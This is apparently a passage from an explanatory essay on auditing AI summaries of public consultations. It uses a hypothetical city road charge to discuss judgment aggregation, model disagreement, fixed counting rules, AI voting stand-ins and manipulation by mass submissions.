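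A fixed list of categories from nutrition experts raised full agreement among the models to 30% of comments. But the list also cut the number of themes from between 137 and 237 per model to about 16, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that the models understood the comments better. They matched human labels on only 41% to 70% of comments. Najera and colleagues argue that officials should read the comments on which models disagree, instead of hiding the disagreement behind one set of labels. Their evidence comes from a single consultation, and one person did the close reading.

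If a test finds bias, telling the model to be fair may not help. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that instructing the model to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on bias related to speaking order. Summarising the debate in stages reduced the bias, but with stages, a majority of majorities may represent only a small share of the people.

Asking a model to judge the summaries saves money but creates another source of error. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models picked the better of two summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent.

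### An audit for the road charge

The city could test its summariser before opening any real letters. It would ask people to write 1,000 test letters, with views in the same proportions as the city's: 400 that accept everything, 200 that accept only p, 200 that accept only q and 200 that accept nothing. Each letter would have a different sender and state a view on all three questions. People should write them because *DOCKET* found that model-written comments contain almost no personal experience.

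The city would then know the correct totals, which are 60% for p, 60% for q and 40% for r. Two readers who don't know which test a summary came from would record its claims about each question. A summary is wrong if it misstates any majority, or if it includes the majorities for p and q but omits the one against the charge.

| Change | What should happen | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
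| None, in 60 runs | 60%, 60% and 40% | The summary says residents want the charge |
| Shuffle the letters, in 60 orders | Same majorities | The verdict follows the first few letters |
| One resident who rejects everything sends 250 extra copies | Same majorities | Support for p and q falls to 48% |
| All 400 supporters sign identical letters | Same majorities | The software keeps one copy, and support for p and q falls to 33% |
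| Supporters and opponents swap writing styles | Same majorities | The better-written side gains support |
| Reword the question in the instructions | Same majorities | "A new tax on drivers" gets a different verdict from "a road charge" |
| Ask only about p and q | 60% and 60%, with no claim about r | The summary says the public backs the charge |
| Use another model | Same majorities | The models report opposite majorities |

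The city should decide in advance how many errors it will tolerate. If it allows none in 60 runs, a summariser that makes an error in 1 of every 20 runs on average would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

A summariser could pass an audit on test letters and still fail on the real ones, which are vaguer and far more numerous. The city could also have people classify 1,000 randomly chosen real letters and compare their totals with the summariser's records. It would need new test letters for each audit, because developers could tune the software to the old ones.

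### Letting a stated rule do the counting

Du's experiment also shows that models can recommend different options when nobody states how to combine people's views. In one case, two people rated five options from 0 to 10. Option C got ratings of 1 and 9, and option D got 4 and 4. C has the higher total, but D is better for the less satisfied person. When the users left the choice of rule to the models, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

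In all 1,500 trials where Du named a rule, the three models applied it correctly. When Du named no rule, they usually picked an option without asking which rule to use. But when the users said the rule was theirs to choose, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked. The trials used groups of two with numerical ratings, so the perfect score is weak evidence about free text. It does suggest that a city should state the rule, and ordinary software can then count the records.

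Aghaebe and colleagues tested this separation in January 2026 with reviews of 914 films. Seven aspects of a film could each get a positive or negative verdict, which gave 128 possible combinations. A fixed rule picked the combination that disagreed least with the critics, and a model then put it into words. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 10 for how clearly the summaries expressed disagreement.

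| Model writing the summary | Model combines the reviews as it writes | Fixed rule combines them first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.18 | 6.42 |

The rule helped the weakest models most, but it made GPT-5 worse on this measure. Some of the Llama models' improvement has little to do with combining opinions, because both models had responded to one film's reviews with computer code instead of a summary.

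The scores for disagreement are also hard to interpret. The rule normally passes on only "positive" or "negative" for each aspect, so the model that writes the summary gets the same input whether critics split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The published examples contrast good acting with a weak plot, rather than critics who liked the plot with critics who didn't. A city using this design should also pass on the number of people on each side.

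The method allows constraints that exclude impossible combinations, but the film experiment needed none. Without a constraint, the rule follows the majority on each question if all the answers are yes or no. It would therefore give the city {p, q, not r}, an inconsistent position with 1.2 million disagreements, fewer than any consistent one. With the constraint, it would find the same three-way tie as before. Aghaebe and colleagues resolve ties by averaging, which would give two-thirds for p, two-thirds for q and one-third for r. These figures are averages of the tied positions, although they could be mistaken for shares of residents.

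Separating the steps lets anyone with the records repeat the count, but it doesn't catch letters that the model misread. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) suggests a remedy in its proposal for choosing which arguments voters see. Software labels each submission when it arrives, and its author can check and correct the label before a published rule uses it. The city could likewise ask a resident, "Have we understood correctly that you think pollution does serious harm but a charge wouldn't cut traffic?"

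### Asking about the reasons and the decision

A city can check for possible contradictions before it collects any views. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) calls an agenda safe for a rule if no combination of consistent individual views can produce an inconsistent result. An agenda is safe for majority voting exactly when every inconsistent set of its propositions includes one or two that are inconsistent by themselves. The road charge agenda fails this check because p, q and not r are inconsistent together, but any two of them are consistent. The check shows that a contradiction is possible, not whether it will happen, and it works only if officials have identified the logical links between propositions.

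The city can check whether majorities contradict each other by asking the same people about p, q and r and publishing how many hold each combination of views. A random sample of 1,000 residents would give each percentage to within about three points, which is accurate enough to reveal the conflict. It would also show whether the people who wrote letters are typical. The form would be longer, and people who expected officials to derive the decision from the reasons might misstate their views. The form would also miss any reason officials had not thought to include, such as the effect on disabled drivers.

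Reporting four positions with the number of people behind each is more honest than one paragraph about "the public". But someone still chooses how many positions to report, and small groups can be left out. People who disagree with the main text could write a minority report in their own words, but the city would need a rule for who may write one. If the rule required a group to include at least 1% of residents, the 2,000 disabled residents would not qualify.

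### Sources, challenges and a final vote

Links to the original comments let readers check a summary against them. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a community with a short generated summary. The tool shows the relevant public comments below the summary, with video from the council meetings where people made them.

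In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a more detailed system, which nobody has yet tested as a whole. Software would link each clause to the contributions it most resembles, then regenerate the clause without them to test whether they had influenced it. In the city, removing one of 400,000 similar letters would change nothing, so every supporter would seem to have had no influence. The software would have to remove whole groups of letters instead.

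Links from a summary to the original letters expose claims that nobody made, but they don't expose what the summary leaves out. The summary "Residents think that pollution does serious harm and that a charge would work" could link to 600,000 genuine letters for each claim and still mislead readers about the charge.

Zaghouani would also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. In an invented example, 12 of 200 people argue for disability access, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects that the draft omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and chooses a better wording from several the software offers. People from under-represented groups could make more challenges than others, and a fifth of active participants together could force a reconsideration.

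These checks take time. Zaghouani estimates that a consultation with 50,000 participants would cost $800 in model fees and need more than 24 hours of human review. Handling challenges could take far longer. If 1% of the million residents each challenged a clause, and each challenge took staff ten minutes, the work would take almost 1,700 hours. People with more free time and confidence would probably challenge more often.

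Finally, a random group of participants would review the text, and everyone would vote on the revised version. Such a vote can stop a text that most people reject, but whoever drafts the text still chooses what it says. Suppose residents approve any text that matches at least two of their three answers. A text that rejects p, q and r would pass with 60%, and the self-contradictory text that accepts p and q but rejects the charge would pass with 80%. The drafter could therefore win approval for a statement that pollution does serious harm or for one that denies it.

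Approval also doesn't show that a text is better than the alternatives. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, reports 58.1% agreement with a policy proposition. It notes that, without a comparison group that saw the original wording, this figure can't show whether rewriting a proposition raised support. A city could put several texts to the vote, including one by opponents, but then someone has to choose the shortlist.

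### Can AI stand in for people who don't take part?

None of these checks helps residents who never write. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; journal version February 2026) tested whether language models could vote on their behalf. The main case was a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend part of the city's budget. The models received information about each voter's background, politics and priorities, then filled in a ballot.

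The AI ballots were poor at predicting individuals' choices. On a measure that compares options in pairs, they matched the real ballots only 5.7% of the time on average, although they reached 84.5% in US national elections. The overall results in Aarau were much closer. Under two proportional voting rules, the projects that won with AI ballots matched the real winners 69.9% of the time on average, considerably more than under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

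One of these rules, equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. Cheap projects then need few supporters, so they often win regardless of who votes. Even with 80% of voters missing and no AI replacements, 84% of the winners stayed the same. Part of the stability therefore comes from the rule rather than from accurate predictions. The proportional rules' advantage shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

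A fair voting rule can thus dampen errors, but this only partly applies to summaries. The voters in Aarau had a fixed list of projects, whereas a summariser has to extract the propositions. One mistake also does limited damage when a budget can fund many projects, but the city either introduces the charge or doesn't. Errors that all favour the same side don't cancel out under any of these rules.

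The choice of rule still matters for a summary. Under the median rule, one misread letter could break the city's three-way tie and reverse the decision. If the summary reports percentages, the same mistake changes each figure by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues don't recommend using AI stand-ins to replace people who choose not to vote. Stand-ins are even less suitable for a consultation meant to discover reasons officials don't already know.

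### Overload and gaming

Publishing all these records and tests could overwhelm the people they are supposed to help. Enríquez and colleagues warn that information overload may be worst for people with less time or education. They also point out that a system could be fully open about how it works and still manipulate people.

But not every citizen has to read the audit. The city could state in one sentence at the top of its report that 60% of residents accept each reason for the charge but only 40% accept both and want the charge. Journalists, researchers and opponents of the policy could examine the rest. Syed and colleagues compare this with counting votes, where an accurate count isn't good enough if nobody can check it. This works only if outsiders have the data and time to investigate, and if officials must respond to what they find. Zaghouani warns that transparency becomes "performative"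 when institutions add ways to challenge a text but don't act on the challenges.

Openness also helps people who want to game the system. In Syed and colleagues' simulations, when a coalition flooded a debate with similar arguments, voters saw 34% of all the reasons in play, down from 81%. Adjusting the rule for how many authors stood behind the links between arguments raised that share only to 44%.

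A secret rule isn't necessarily safer, because campaigners can experiment with it and insiders may already know it. Under the published rule, voters saw only about 3.5 percentage points fewer of the available reasons than under the best possible selection. However, when every submission gave real reasons, the rule covered no more of them than a random selection did. For the road charge, the city could publish the counting rule in advance but keep the test letters secret until the consultation closes.

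### What an audit can show about the agenda

Tests of order, duplicates and style check for changes that should never happen. But adding or dropping a proposition may change the answer even when the summariser works perfectly. Dietrich's theorem on agenda manipulation means that, on almost all agendas, no acceptable rule can prevent this, so better software can't either.

An audit can't identify a neutral agenda to use as the standard. The auditor also has to choose which propositions to test, and even 20 propositions can be combined into more than a million agendas. If nobody thinks of exempting disabled drivers, for example, no test will show how that option would have changed the result.

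An audit can try the obvious alternatives and report whether the answer changes. In the original city, voting on the charge gives "no" and voting on the reasons gives "yes", so officials should publish both results and defend their choice between them. In the earlier variant of the city, where residents' opinions lined up along a single dimension, both procedures and the median rule would give "no", even if someone listed a claim twice. Officials there could report that residents oppose the charge, because their choice among these questions would not have decided the result.
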